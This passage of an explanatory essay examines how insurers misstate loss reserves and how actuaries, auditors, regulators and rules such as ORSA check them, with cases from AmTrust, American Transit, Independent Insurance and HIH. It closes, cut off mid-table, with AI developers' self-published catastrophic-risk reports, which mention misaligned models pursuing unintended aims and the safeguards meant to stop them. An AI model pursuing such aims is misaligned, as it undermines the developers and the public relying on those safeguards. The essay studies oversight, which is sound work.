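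The evidence on executives' shares is mixed. Eckles and Halek found under-reserving by managers who exercised their options, which suggests intent, while Berry-Stölzle and colleagues found it among those who held on to theirs, which suggests optimism. The timing of revisions is hard to use as evidence because each revision is itself part of profit. Grace and Leverty tested several motives together, but this method shows only which rewards are associated with the errors, not whether managers believed their own figures.

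Motivated reasoning makes that last distinction especially difficult. A manager who comes to believe a convenient reserve estimate will under-reserve when it helps them and stop when it doesn't, just as a liar would. The sincere manager will also set prices too low and keep the company's shares. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what management believed at the time, such as internal estimates and pricing papers, which insurers don't include in Schedule P.

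## What outside checks have changed

Researchers can see how an insurer's reserves change after a new rule or a change of reviewer, even without knowing what management believed. But it is hard to attribute the change to the rule or the reviewer, because something else has usually changed too. When a rule covers every insurer from the same day, there are no unaffected insurers to compare them with. Insurers also choose their own auditors and actuaries, so a careful company may have both a strict reviewer and accurate reserves without one causing the other.

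Many of these studies report that a check made reserves more "conservative", meaning higher. A higher reserve is more accurate only if the insurer had been recording too little, and in many samples most insurers recorded too much.

### Capital rules and accredited regulators

The risk-based capital rules of 1994 gave US regulators a second solvency test alongside the IRIS ratios. Regulators can take control of an insurer whose capital falls far enough below the required level. Gaver and Paterson's 1999 study of 4,173 firm-years found that insurers had less incentive to avoid unusual IRIS ratios once the capital rules were in place.

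The capital rules reached all insurers at about the same time, so this is a before-and-after comparison. It is more convincing than most such comparisons because a general change, such as a fall in claims costs, would have altered everyone's reserve errors without making insurers care less about one particular threshold.

Total bias may not have fallen, because the new test also uses the insurer's own reserve. Suppose a simplified rule requires 20 cents of capital for each dollar of reserves. An insurer with reserves of $250 million and a surplus of $100 million needs $50 million, so it has 200 percent of the requirement. If it cuts its reserves by $10 million, its surplus rises to $110 million before tax and the requirement falls to $48 million, raising the ratio to 229 percent. Goh and colleagues found that capital rules affect where insurers place their errors, which suggests that some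 of the manipulation moved to the new limit.

In the 1990s the NAIC also began accrediting state insurance departments that met its standards for solvency laws, staff and examinations. Gaver and Paterson reported in 2000 that weak insurers under-reserved less once their home state was accredited. States qualified at different times, so researchers can compare insurers under accredited and unaccredited regulators in the same year, when both faced the same surprises in claims costs. However, a state that had just had expensive insurer failures might have tightened its supervision even without accreditation.

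### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It made top managers of listed companies personally certify their accounts, raised the penalties for fraud and strengthened the independence of auditors. The act aimed to increase transparency. Insurance Journal's *Has Sarbanes-Oxley Made Insurance Riskier?* (2023) points out that transparency is different from solvency.

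The timing makes its effect on reserves hard to measure. Weiss, Cheng and Lin (2024), in *In-House Provision of Corporate Services*, give the average reserve error for each year in a sample of 7,455 firm-years, about two-thirds of them from insurers that were not listed:

| Year | Average reserve error (% of assets) |
|---|---|
| 1999 | −1.1 |
| 2000 | −3.0 |
| 2001 | −3.5 |
| 2002 | −2.6 |
| 2003 | −0.3 |
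| 2004 | +1.6 |
| 2005 | +3.0 |
| 2006 | +3.5 |

The industry moved from under-reserving to over-reserving just as the Act took effect. In *Personal vs. Corporate Goals*, Fiordelisi, Meles and colleagues (2013) studied 54 listed insurers from 1995 to 2005 and concluded that the Act had restrained under-reserving. They also found that financial weakness and managers' pay had less influence on reserves afterwards. Because their sample included no unlisted insurers, they couldn't separate the Act's effects from the general shift toward over-reserving.

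Eckles and colleagues also found a clear link between new restricted stock and over-reserving from 1992 to 2000, but the link was not statistically significant from 2001 to 2004. They call the later result preliminary because it is based on only 98 firm-years. The later period also begins more than a year before the Act and includes a stock market slump.

Mutual and private insurers offer a better test because the Act didn't apply to them. Ma and Pope (2020), in *The impact of Sarbanes–Oxley on property-casualty insurer loss reserve estimates*, subtracted the change in reserve errors at these insurers from the change at listed insurers, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if the average error fell from 6 to 4 percent of assets at listed insurers and from 7 to 5 percent at the others, the Act's estimated effect would be zero. Ma and Pope found that errors at listed insurers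 shrank significantly after 2002, but that the Act was not the reason. In 2013, Carrier Management reported that researchers at Illinois State University and Pinnacle Actuarial Resources had reached a similar conclusion, finding the same persistent patterns in reserve errors before and after the Act.

This design could miss a real effect if unlisted insurers copied the new standards, and there is some sign that they did. Weiss and colleagues cite a 2012 study by He, Miller and Yang, which found that large private insurers, as well as listed ones, made their boards more independent after the Act.

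Weiss and colleagues found that reserves at healthy listed insurers rose after 2002, even after allowing for the average change each year. This is compatible with Ma and Pope's result, because they measured the size of errors in either direction. In an earlier version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues found that errors grew at healthy listed insurers, because companies whose reserves were already too high raised them further. Errors shrank at weak listed insurers. If the Act caused both changes, it made the accounts of healthy insurers more cautious but less accurate.

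### Employees and outsiders as actuaries

In-house actuaries certified about 60 percent of US property and casualty reserves by value between 1999 and 2010. They may know the claims better than a consultant would, but they depend on the company for their salary and promotion.

Weiss and colleagues compared insurers that use in-house actuaries with those that use external ones. Because the two groups differ in size and type of business, the researchers also paired 1,411 observations from the first group with similar observations from the second. These are the results from the matched sample, where a negative figure means more under-reserving or less over-reserving.

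| Difference or change (% of assets) | Weak insurers | Healthy insurers |
|---|---|---|
| In-house instead of external actuary, unlisted insurers | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| After Sarbanes-Oxley, listed insurers with external actuaries | +1.3 | +1.6 |
| After Sarbanes-Oxley, listed insurers with in-house actuaries | −0.2 (not significant) | +2.3 |

At a weak insurer with $631 million of assets, roughly the average in the study, 3 percent is about $19 million. The difference between in-house and external actuaries is a tenth as large at healthy insurers, as one would expect if managers pressure their actuaries mainly when the company is in trouble. Before the Act, weak listed insurers showed no significant difference, perhaps because investors were also monitoring them.

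The direction of causation is uncertain. Managers who want a low reserve might prefer to have an employee certify it, and matching insurers on size and business mix can't remove a difference in intentions. But the comparison may understate the value of an outsider, because the in-house group had some outside checking too. US auditing guidance requires an additional external review when an insurer's employee certifies the reserves.

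The result for weak insurers after Sarbanes-Oxley is less reliable. In the matched sample, reserves rose only at those with external actuaries, which suggests that the law did little where the actuary was an employee. But in the full sample, reserves rose by about 3 percent of assets whether the actuary was external or an employee. The weak group also shrank, from 37 percent of observations up to 2002 to 14 percent afterwards (calculated from the published averages), so the later results probably come from a different set of companies.

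Some in-house actuaries are also officers of the company, which brings them closer to management. *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion* compares them with in-house actuaries who are not officers, using data from 2007 to 2014, and reports more frequent under-reserving among the officers. Both groups are employees, so a general difference between employees and consultants can't explain the result. But companies decide whom to make an officer, and those that make their actuaries officers may differ in other ways.

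Comparing the same company before and after it changes actuaries removes some of these differences. *Actuaries Switching and Reserve Error in the U.S. Property Casualty Insurance Industry* finds that insurers were less likely to under-reserve after a switch. A new actuary may be less attached to the old estimate, or less willing to defend it. The insurer may also have switched because its shortfall had become obvious, in which case the reserves might have risen under the old actuary too.

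However, a 2012 Canadian study by Kelly, Kleffner and Li, cited by Weiss and colleagues, found no significant link between in-house actuaries and the size of reserve errors. The study ignored the direction of the errors, so it could have missed a shift from over-reserving to under-reserving.

### Auditors and state examiners

Petroni and Beasley (1996), in *Errors in Accounting Estimates and Their Relation to Audit Firm Type*, found that clients of large audit firms did not generally report reserves more accurately. A large firm has a reputation to protect and plenty of money for an injured investor to sue for, which should give it reason to audit carefully, but a reserve is difficult for a firm of any size to challenge without actuarial skills. Gaver and Paterson's 2001 study supports this explanation, since it found that weak insurers under-reserved less when a large auditor worked with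 specialist actuaries.

Both studies compare insurers that chose their own reviewers. A weak company that hires a large auditor and a specialist actuary may already have decided to report honestly, perhaps to reassure customers. The contrast between the two studies is still useful, because a company that only wanted the prestige of a large auditor could have hired one without also hiring a specialist actuary.

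Gaver and Paterson found in 2007 that auditors of financially weak insurers were stricter with the clients that mattered most to the local office. An office might be reluctant to upset a client that provides much of its income, but if that client fails after the auditor has approved a low reserve, the lawsuits and loss of reputation could cost the office more than the fees were worth. Dependence on fees may encourage strictness only where a failure is likely and the auditor can expect blame, so it could still do harm elsewhere.

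State regulators also examine insurers and, unlike auditors, can suspend or revoke a company's licence. Bisco, Booker and Reddic found that insurers reported more conservative reserves in the year of an examination and the two years after, according to Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting*.

If reserves rise after a routine examination, that is good evidence that the examination caused the increase, because the timing of a routine examination has little to do with the state of the insurer's reserves. If the examiners came because they were worried, the insurer may have been about to raise its reserves anyway. Reddic, a former state insurance regulator, says the results imply that examinations protect consumers by reducing risky under-reserving. For that to be true, the increases would have to occur at insurers that were short of reserves,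 since extra reserves do less for customers of an insurer that already has plenty.

### Boards, reinsurers and agents

There is only weak evidence that oversight by an insurer's board makes its reserves more accurate. Eckles and colleagues looked at board size, the share of outside directors and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. None of these had a significant direct link with reserve errors between 1992 and 2000.

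The study found some evidence of an indirect effect, because the connection between executives' pay and reserves varied with the structure of the board. This test grouped together boards with at least two features that might weaken oversight: large size, few outsiders, or a chief executive as chair. The result suggests that some boards allow pay to influence reserves more than others do. But boards also set executives' pay, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of board structure from that of pay. From 2001 to 2004, insurers whose chief executive chaired the board under-reserved more, although this result was only weakly significant and disappeared when reserve errors were divided by reserves rather than total assets.

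The audit committee may matter more than the board as a whole. *Reserve Management and Audit Committee Characteristics* reports more conservative reserves at insurers whose audit committees were larger, met more often and had more members with accounting expertise. The study controls for other features of the board and for Sarbanes-Oxley, but a cautious company may both appoint more accountants and set higher reserves, and a company with known problems may hold more meetings.

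Reinsurers and agents have a financial stake in how an insurer sets its reserves. Many insurers pay agents a contingent commission, which rises with the profit on the business they bring in. Over-reserving makes that business look less profitable, which delays or reduces the agent's pay. It also makes the insurer look like a worse risk to reinsurers. Among US insurers from 1997 to 2000, those that bought more reinsurance or paid contingent commissions over-reserved by less. Neither arrangement was clearly linked to the size of under-reserving errors.

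This makes sense for agents, who have no reason to object to a low reserve because it raises their commission. Reinsurers do have a reason to object, and perhaps they recognized that reserves were too low when they set their terms, which would leave insurers with little to gain by changing the reserves. The comparison controls for lasting differences between companies, but an insurer that changes its reinsurance may change its business at the same time.

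### Making insurers assess their own risks

The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) is broader than the checks discussed so far, which all concern a number in the accounts. It is the insurance rule most like asking an AI developer to assess the risks of its own models. A large US insurer must identify all its important risks, decide how much risk it will accept, test whether its capital would survive bad scenarios, and have a system for keeping directors and senior managers informed. Each year it sends a summary to the regulator in its lead state, usually the one where it has its headquarters, but the regulator doesn't automatically receive the detailed calculations.

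Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?*, tested whether this exercise changed how insurers behaved. They studied 139 listed US insurers from 2007 to 2019, including health insurers and property and casualty companies. For each year, they recorded whether a state had penalised the insurer for an insurance violation, such as calculating claims wrongly, overcharging or misleading customers. Most penalties were small, with a median of $15,000, but in 2010 New York fined UnitedHealth $5.05 million and ordered it to refund $114.5 million to customers.

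Two features of the law created comparison groups. States adopted ORSA at different times: six in 2013, thirteen in 2014, fifteen in 2015, five in 2016 and ten in 2017. Insurers with less than $500 million in yearly premiums were exempt. The simplest comparison uses only the exemption:

| Share of firm-years with an insurance violation | Before ORSA | After ORSA | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
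| Covered insurers | 31.2% | 43.4% | +12.2 |
| Exempt insurers | 2.8% | 2.0% | −0.8 |

These changes differ by 13 points, but small insurers had so few violations before ORSA that their record is weak evidence of what large insurers would have done without it.

Hills and colleagues therefore also used the adoption dates. For each year, they compared newly covered insurers with exempt ones and with large insurers whose states had not yet adopted the rule. They left out insurers that had come under ORSA earlier, because their violations might still have been rising in response to it and distorted the comparison. They also controlled for fixed differences between companies and for changes that affected all insurers in a given year.

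On this measure, ORSA made a violation about 6.5 percentage points more likely. That is half the simple estimate but still about a fifth of the 31 percent rate before ORSA. Covered and uncovered insurers had followed similar trends beforehand. The rise became statistically significant two years after adoption and lasted more than five years.

#### Did managers learn that violations were cheap?

Hills and colleagues think managers had been overestimating the cost of breaking the rules. Suppose an insurer could save $8 million by handling claims more aggressively. Its managers don't know how much a violation would hurt its reputation, so they fear a total cost of $10 million and hold back. ORSA then requires them to study the question, and they conclude that the likely cost is $6 million, which makes the violation look worthwhile. In a 2014 risk report that Hills and colleagues reproduce, one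 insurer rated regulatory risk as medium in likelihood but low in impact.

The pattern across companies fits this explanation. The increase was 11.3 points at complex insurers, where managers presumably had more to learn, while simpler insurers showed no significant change. The measure of complexity, the file size of the company's annual report, is crude. Violations also rose by more than 10 points at insurers that already had a record of them, and hardly at all at the rest. Violations unrelated to insurance, such as breaches of workplace safety rules, did not increase, and an insurer has little to gain from those.

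None of this shows what managers learned. Complex companies and earlier offenders are also where a more attentive regulator would be likely to find violations.

#### Or did regulators catch more?

Regulators can penalize only the misconduct they discover, so recorded violations could have risen because ORSA helped them find more. Hills and colleagues tested this by comparing the lead state, which receives the summary report, with the other states where the insurer operates. If the report were the reason, the increase should have been concentrated in the lead state. But the increase there was 2.7 points and not statistically significant, while the other states had a statistically significant increase of 5.3 points.

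They say they "rule out" better detection, but the test is too weak for that. The difference between 2.7 and 5.3 points was not statistically significant. An insurer also has only one lead state and may operate in dozens of others, so most of any increase would probably appear in the others whatever its cause. The test does count against the idea that the summary report alone led regulators to the violations, but it is weaker evidence against a general improvement in supervision at the same time.

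Alternatively, ORSA may have led managers to discover violations and report them. Hills and colleagues argue that this would have caused only a brief rise while companies cleared up old problems, whereas the increase persisted. They also found that violations after ORSA did less damage to a company's market value, which fits managers choosing violations that cost the company less but could also mean that regulators were catching more minor offences.

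The design gives fairly good evidence that ORSA increased recorded violations at large listed insurers, weaker evidence that it increased misconduct, and no evidence about reserve errors. An insurer could treat customers worse while estimating its liabilities more accurately, since ORSA may help it both understand its risks and profit from them. Share prices of covered insurers became less volatile after adoption, so ORSA may well have reduced some risks. Researchers could use the same adoption dates to test for an effect on reserves, because Schedule P now shows at least five years of later revisions for every year from 2013 to 2017.

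## Cases: AmTrust, American Transit, Independent Insurance and HIH

Insurers' filings show how far an estimate moved and in which direction, but not who chose the figure or what that person knew when choosing it. Lawsuits, regulators' letters and official inquiries sometimes provide that information. The records of four insurers illustrate different ways in which the people responsible for checking reserves can fail to correct a low one.

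### AmTrust

AmTrust Financial Services, a New York company that mainly insures businesses, increased its premiums from $1.2 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2015. In June 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued AmTrust and its former finance chief, Ronald Pipoly, over the company's loss reserves for those years. They settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations, so no court has tested them.

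The SEC's *Complaint* (2020) describes a process with four steps:

1. Actuaries estimated the losses of AmTrust's subsidiaries. The US subsidiaries recorded reserves close to the estimates of AmTrust's main outside actuary and filed them with state regulators.
2. When AmTrust combined the subsidiaries' accounts into one set for investors, Pipoly made his own estimate of the group's reserves.
3. He lowered the group's reserves to match it and left the subsidiaries' books alone.
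4. He then checked that the new total was still inside the outside actuary's range of reasonable estimates.

Until 2012 Pipoly made the reductions through AmTrust's reinsurance subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Bermuda passed losses to subsidiaries in Luxembourg, and the two sets of books matched. During consolidation he lowered only the Luxembourg losses, which removed part of the liability from the group's accounts. From 2013 he had accountants enter lump-sum reductions directly.

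| Year | Reduction made that year ($m) | Losses reported that year ($m) | Running total of reductions ($m) | Reserves reported at year-end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 31.9 | 327.8 | 31.9 | 1,091.9 |
| 2010 | 62.1 | 471.5 | 94.0 | 1,263.5 |
| 2011 | 96.1 | 678.3 | 190.0 | 1,879.2 |
| 2012 | 73.8 | 922.7 | 263.8 | 2,426.4 |
| 2013 | 74.2 | 1,517.4 | 74.2 | 4,368.2 |
| 2014 | 23.3 | 2,342.6 | 97.5 | 5,664.2 |
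| 2015 | 227.4 | 2,682.2 | 325.0 | 7,208.4 |

The reductions were large, equal to 14 percent of the group's reported losses in 2011 and 8.5 percent in 2015. Without the 2015 reduction, AmTrust's pre-tax profit would have been $227 million lower.

The running total restarts in 2013 because Pipoly changed his method, and the SEC does not explain what happened to the $263.8 million he had built up by then. AmTrust may have reversed it, or the actuaries may have lowered their figures as old claims closed. It probably did not stay in place, because that would have put the 2013 reserve $338 million below the actuaries' figures, which is hard to fit inside a range that was then a little over $400 million wide.

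#### Inside the range

AmTrust's total reserve was always within the outside actuary's range, but it was also always below the subsidiaries' combined figure and almost always below the actuary's central estimate. The range widened to more than $700 million in 2014 and more than $900 million in 2015. If the range was roughly symmetrical, its lower end in 2015 was about $450 million below the central estimate, which left room for the whole $325 million.

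The range therefore did little to restrain Pipoly. It also applied only to the group's total reserves, so the reserves for one segment could have been far too low while the total stayed within the range. The reductions were especially large in one segment, AmTrust's specialty programs.

Pipoly's explanation was that AmTrust was handling more claims itself instead of paying outside administrators, which management expected to make future claims cheaper. Management also expected the company's growing market position to reduce medical and legal costs. Adjusting for such savings could be reasonable, since standard actuarial methods are slow to reflect a change in how an insurer handles claims. But according to the SEC, Pipoly didn't understand the actuaries' work well enough to know whether they had already allowed for these savings. If an actuary has already cut an estimate from $100 million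 to $95 million because of better claims handling, a finance chief who takes off another $5 million for the same reason counts the saving twice.

Nobody else at AmTrust reviewed Pipoly's reductions or fully understood how he arrived at them. He kept no supporting documents, and the company had no memos, emails or notes from the time recording his reasoning, so it is difficult to tell whether he expected claims to cost less or started from the profit he wanted to report.

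The SEC alleged negligence, not deliberate fraud. Its case concerned AmTrust's statements to investors and its records and controls, and did not depend on whether claims later cost more than the reserve. According to the SEC's *Insurance Company and Former CFO Charged With Faulty Loss Reserves Disclosures* (2020), the defendants agreed to pay $10.5 million. AmTrust's penalty was $10.3 million. Pipoly agreed to pay a $75,000 penalty and give up $140,000 plus about $22,500 in interest.

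#### What Schedule P would have missed

The reductions never appeared in the US subsidiaries' regulatory filings, so AmTrust's reserve error calculated from Schedule P would reflect the subsidiaries' figures rather than the lower ones investors saw.

This limits what studies of regulatory filings can show. At a listed group, managers who care about the share price or their bonuses can leave the regulatory reserves alone and change only the consolidated accounts. Studies that find no manipulation in Schedule P, such as the one on insurers' share sales, can't rule that out. AmTrust sold securities to investors during these years, and Pipoly received performance-based pay, though the SEC did not allege that he lowered the reserves to earn it.

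### American Transit

Outsiders knew for decades about the shortfall at American Transit Insurance Company, a family-owned firm that insures about 60 percent of New York City's taxis and ride-hailing cars. *R Street Institute Letter to New York Governor Hochul* (Theodorou, 2024) lists the findings of the state regulator and outside actuaries. In 1979 the regulator found the company's reserves inadequate, and in 1986 it found that liabilities exceeded assets by $6.2 million. The gap grew to $79.3 million by 1997, $254.4 million by 2013 and $665.5 million by 2023.

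The state tried several times to intervene. In 1979 it asked a court to liquidate the company, but the court refused and two higher courts upheld the decision. In 1987 it sought to put the company into rehabilitation, in which the state takes control of an insurer and tries to restore it. That case ended when the parent company put in $6.6 million. The state tried again in 1991. A referee recommended new capital instead of liquidation, and in 1996 the two sides reached a confidential settlement that kept the company in business.

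#### An actuary the company could ignore

American Transit's own outside actuaries also called the reserves deficient. The table combines their opinions with the company's accounts.

| End of year | Reserve recorded ($m) | Shortfall according to the actuary ($m) | Reported surplus ($m) | Surplus with the shortfall corrected ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 47.1 | 31 | just under 31 | about 0 |
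| 2020 | 190 | 508.8 | 78 | −431 |
| 2023 | 187 | 690.7 | 26 | −665 |
| 2025 | 998.9 | 237.6 | −795 | −1,033 |

Actuarial opinions that call reserves deficient are extremely rare. Derek Freihaut, a consulting actuary, told Jacobs and Leone (2021) that he and a colleague had looked at more than 2,400 opinions and found only six. He explained that the actuary and the company usually talk first, and either the company raises its reserve or the actuary accepts one of its arguments.

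American Transit formally rejected its actuary's reports for 2017 and 2018, which put the shortfall in its reserves at $36 million and $45 million. In 2021 it rejected the report of a new actuary, Ronald Kuehn of Huggins Actuarial Services, who put the shortfall at $508.8 million. Its finance chief cited the "unique nature" of the New York market, the effect of the pandemic, and the company's own efforts to investigate fraud. As at AmTrust, management justified a figure below the actuary's partly by citing its own improvements. The company's auditor said it had been unable to do enough work to judge whether the reserves were adequate.

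The jump from $45 million to $508.8 million in two years suggests that the earlier actuary's warnings were right but much too mild. In 2013 that actuary's figure implied a surplus of about zero, while the regulator calculated a deficit of $254.4 million. The regulator may have benefited from hindsight, because its examinations can finish long after the year they cover. Still, someone who saw only the actuary's opinion would have thought the problem modest.

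The routine IRIS screen should have caught it too. One of its ratios divides a year's adverse development, the increase in the estimated cost of old claims, by the insurer's previous surplus. A result of 20 percent or more is considered unusual. American Transit's ratio was between 154 and 201 percent every year from 2015 to 2020.

#### Staying open

A company can survive such revisions only if it can cover them from another source. Aleph Blog's *When Should the New Yew York Department of Financial Services have Rehabilitated*, by a former life insurance actuary who later analysed insurers for a hedge fund, estimates how much American Transit set aside for each new year's claims.

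| Period | First estimate of new claims (% of premiums) |
|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | 81.2 |
| 2014–2018 | 60.7 |
| 2019–2023 | 27.6 |

The company's recorded claims and claims expenses, including revisions to older years, averaged 95.8 percent of premiums from 2009 to 2023. It set aside only $27.60 of each $100 of premiums for new claims, which left up to $68 to cover earlier shortfalls in its reserves. The company also roughly doubled its business in the five years after 2013, which brought in more premiums to cover old claims. The blog calls these estimates rough, but making them took only three hours and seven numbers from the company's public filings.

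The regulator, New York's Department of Financial Services, described the same problem in a letter to American Transit on 3 April 2024, quoted in Insurance Journal's *NYC’s Largest Cab Insurer Ordered to Explore Sale After Losses* (2024). The department called the reserves "massively deficient" and said that without new capital the company could only use current premiums to pay past claims, which "leaves no assets to pay for the claims incurred by current policyholders". It told American Transit to look for funding at once. In a second letter, on 17 May, it recommended that the company recover $22 million it had paid to affiliates and, as bonuses, to its officers.

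American Transit then recognised most of the shortfall. It reported a net loss of $705.1 million for the first half of 2024, which took its surplus from $26 million to minus $677.9 million, according to S&P Global (2024). The department also published its examination reports on the company for the first time in nearly 40 years.

Kuehn's opinion of 3 March 2026, reproduced in AutoMarketplace's *American Transit's Financial Hole Widens to Nearly $1 Billion*, shows that the correction was incomplete. American Transit's reserve of $998.9 million was $237.6 million less than the lowest amount Kuehn considered reasonable. He concluded that the reserves didn't meet the requirements of New York's insurance laws or accepted actuarial standards.

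American Transit was still selling policies in spring 2026. Insurance Journal's *New York Considers Making Property Insurers Cover Taxi Claims Losses* (2024) reports that New York City's taxi regulator had proposed a rule requiring vehicles to have cover from a "solvent and responsible" company, and that the regulator said at the hearing that American Transit could continue under it. The company earned $13.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, which reduced the deficit it acknowledges to $784 million. At that rate, it would need more than 14 years to eliminate the deficit, even if its own reserve estimate were right.

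#### Fraud, prices or toleration

American Transit blames fraud and rising costs. New York requires insurers to pay the medical bills of people hurt in car accidents, regardless of fault. From 1998, the city's taxi regulator required $200,000 of this cover per person, four times the state minimum. Insurance Insider US's *American Transit* quotes lawyers and insurers who say that the higher limit attracted organised gangs that stage accidents and bill for needless treatment. American Transit estimates that 60 to 70 percent of the more than 250,000 claims it processes each year are fraudulent. In December 2024 it sued more than 180 defendants for $450 million, but it later dropped its claims against many of them.

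Fraud can explain why claims are expensive, but it explains under-reserving much less well, because an insurer that has paid fraudulent claims every year for 45 years can include them in its forecasts. Fraud also affects Hereford, American Transit's main rival, which made a net profit of $11.4 million in 2025. Hereford's underwriting loss that year was about 2 percent of its premiums, compared with 14 percent for American Transit. Part of that difference could come from Hereford choosing safer drivers.

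Low prices are the second explanation. *The NYC Taxi & For-Hire Vehicle Insurance Crisis*, a report from UTRC, a New York transport research centre, says that American Transit consistently charged too little to cover its claims and won customers from insurers that charged more. Insurance insiders told the researchers that the state then cited American Transit's low rates when it refused other companies' requests for increases. If so, American Transit's low reserve harmed the rest of the market, because it made those rates look adequate. The evidence comes from interviews with people in the industry, including competitors who had lost business.

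In December 2025 the state changed its approach to prices and asked insurers to reset their rates to levels that actuaries could justify, an average rise of 25 percent over three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Says Cab, Rideshare Insurance Rates to Rise 25%* (2025). The city has also halved the required no-fault cover to $100,000, and the state has passed a law against fraudulent claims. These changes should make new policies less costly to the company, but they can do little to reduce what it owes for accidents that have already happened.

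Neither fraud nor low prices explains why American Transit stayed open when its reserves were known to be deficient. The regulator closed three smaller insurers in the same market, Fiduciary in 2017 and Park and Global Liberty in 2021. In Park's case, a judge found that the company had tried to "intentionally suppress its reserves" and conceal its insolvency, according to a decision published by the New York Courts. American Transit had a far larger deficit, but closing it would also do far more damage. It covered about 72,000 vehicles, and its reported deficit was roughly $760 million at the end of 2024, while the state funds that pay the claims of failed insurers held $300 million.

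Many in the industry think the state deliberately tolerated the insolvency. When UTRC asked people to rate the causes of the crisis from 0 to 5, weak regulation averaged 4.1, American Transit's underpricing 3.8 and insurance fraud 3.5 (calculated from the published distribution of answers). But only 23 people responded, mostly from insurers, brokers and transport companies, and neither regulator took part. The earlier court defeats suggest that the state did try to act, but they don't explain the years from 1996 to 2024, when the deficit grew about eightfold and the department brought no publicly known case to close the company. Toleration is the best explanation for that period, and the company's size is the likely reason for it.

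### Independent Insurance and HIH

The British insurer Independent Insurance collapsed in June 2001. Prosecutors at the Serious Fraud Office later showed that executives had withheld claims data from the company's outside actuaries and had not disclosed the full terms of reinsurance contracts that made the company's finances look better. In 2007 a jury convicted the chief executive, Michael Bright, and two colleagues of conspiracy to defraud, and the judge sentenced Bright to seven years in prison.

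Withholding claims data from an actuary can lower the estimate by more than the amount withheld, because the actuary's method multiplies the omission. Suppose an insurer has £100 million of reported claims from the latest year, and claims usually grow by half before they close. With complete data, the actuary would predict £150 million. If managers leave out £10 million of claims, the actuary predicts 90 × 1.5 = £135 million, which is £15 million too little. Management can then record what the actuary recommends, so a regulator who compares the two figures will see no difference. The actuary's range will not reveal the omission either, because it is centred on the wrong number.

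HIH, one of Australia's largest insurers, failed in March 2001 with an estimated shortfall of between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion. A Royal Commission under Justice Neville Owen concluded in its 2003 report, *The Failure of HIH Insurance*, that the main cause was inadequate provision for future claims. HIH generally set its reserves at its actuary's central estimate, with no margin. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly around that estimate, reserves set this way have about an even chance of being too small.

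HIH recorded a central estimate, which would not by itself count as shading. US insurers can do the same and rely on their surplus to absorb bad outcomes, but HIH had too little surplus, and its estimates were too low to begin with. It had also bought another insurer, FAI, whose reserves were deficient, and it improved its reported results with reinsurance contracts that transferred little risk. The commission attributed the failure mostly to mismanagement, though courts later jailed several executives, including the founder, Ray Williams. From July 2002, the Australian regulator required reserves with at least a 75 percent chance of being sufficient.

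### Where the checks failed

All four companies used outside actuaries. Studies link outside actuaries to less under-reserving at weak insurers, but in these cases their work protected no one, for reasons that differed between the companies.

| Company | What the actuary provided | What management did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmTrust | An estimate and a wide reasonable range | Lowered the group's figure within the range | Someone to review the override |
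| American Transit | Repeated warnings of a shortfall | Rejected them | A regulator that acted on the warnings |
| Independent Insurance | An estimate from incomplete data | Withheld claims | An outside check of the data against the claims files |
| HIH | A central estimate | Recorded it without a margin | Enough money to survive an ordinary error |

A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. American Transit didn't need a more independent actuary, since Kuehn was already telling the regulator that the company was insolvent. Publishing Kuehn's opinion earlier might have helped, because brokers and competitors could have pressed the state to respond. At Independent, publishing the opinion would only have spread a misleading figure. A required margin might have protected HIH's policyholders from moderate errors, but a manager with AmTrust's freedom to adjust the result could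 have cancelled out the margin.

AmTrust's failure would have been the cheapest to prevent. Requiring the finance chief to record each departure from the actuaries' figures, with the reason and the amount, would have cost almost nothing. It would also have let directors test those reasons. For example, if management expects to save $50 million by handling its own claims, directors can check a year later whether claims have become cheaper.

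### Why the cases are not typical

Only a tiny share of insurers collapse or are prosecuted. US regulators put ten insurers into liquidation or rehabilitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026). That count leaves out any insurer that understates its reserves and then is lucky with its claims, and any insurer that the regulator allows to stay open, like American Transit.

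Under-reserving could be uncommon among insurers even if most of those that failed had done it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 insurers under-reserve, and 10 percent of those fail, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Then 10 of the 19 failed insurers will have under-reserved, although only a tenth of all insurers did.

The sample also leaves out insurers that over-reserved, as most US insurers did according to the filings. Nobody liquidates an insurer for setting aside too much, and the harm to others, such as lost tax revenue or inflated prices for customers, rarely becomes a public scandal.

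Prosecutors and regulators favour cases they can prove. At Independent Insurance, the missing claims were physical evidence of concealment. AmTrust had no record of Pipoly's reasoning, and the SEC alleged only negligence. A manager who stays inside the actuary's range and writes a plausible memo is unlikely to face a case.

Successful checks are just as hard to see. When an actuary objects and the company raises its reserve before filing, as Freihaut says often happens, the public sees only another opinion that the reserves are reasonable.

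## How AI developers have estimated their own catastrophic risk

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to publish estimates of the risk that their models will cause a catastrophe. In a risk report, a developer states such an estimate and argues for it. Most of the public evidence about the quality of these estimates concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because it publishes long risk reports and has let an outside evaluator compare them with unpublished material.

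### What a risk report contains

Anthropic writes its own risk reports and publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July, including Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

The headline estimates are words, such as "low" and "very low", rather than probabilities. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic also gave a "low" rating to the risk from automated research, in which AI could speed up the development of more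 dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less sure of this rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests.

The misalignment estimate in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines judgements about three kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | How dangerous it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
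|---|---|---|
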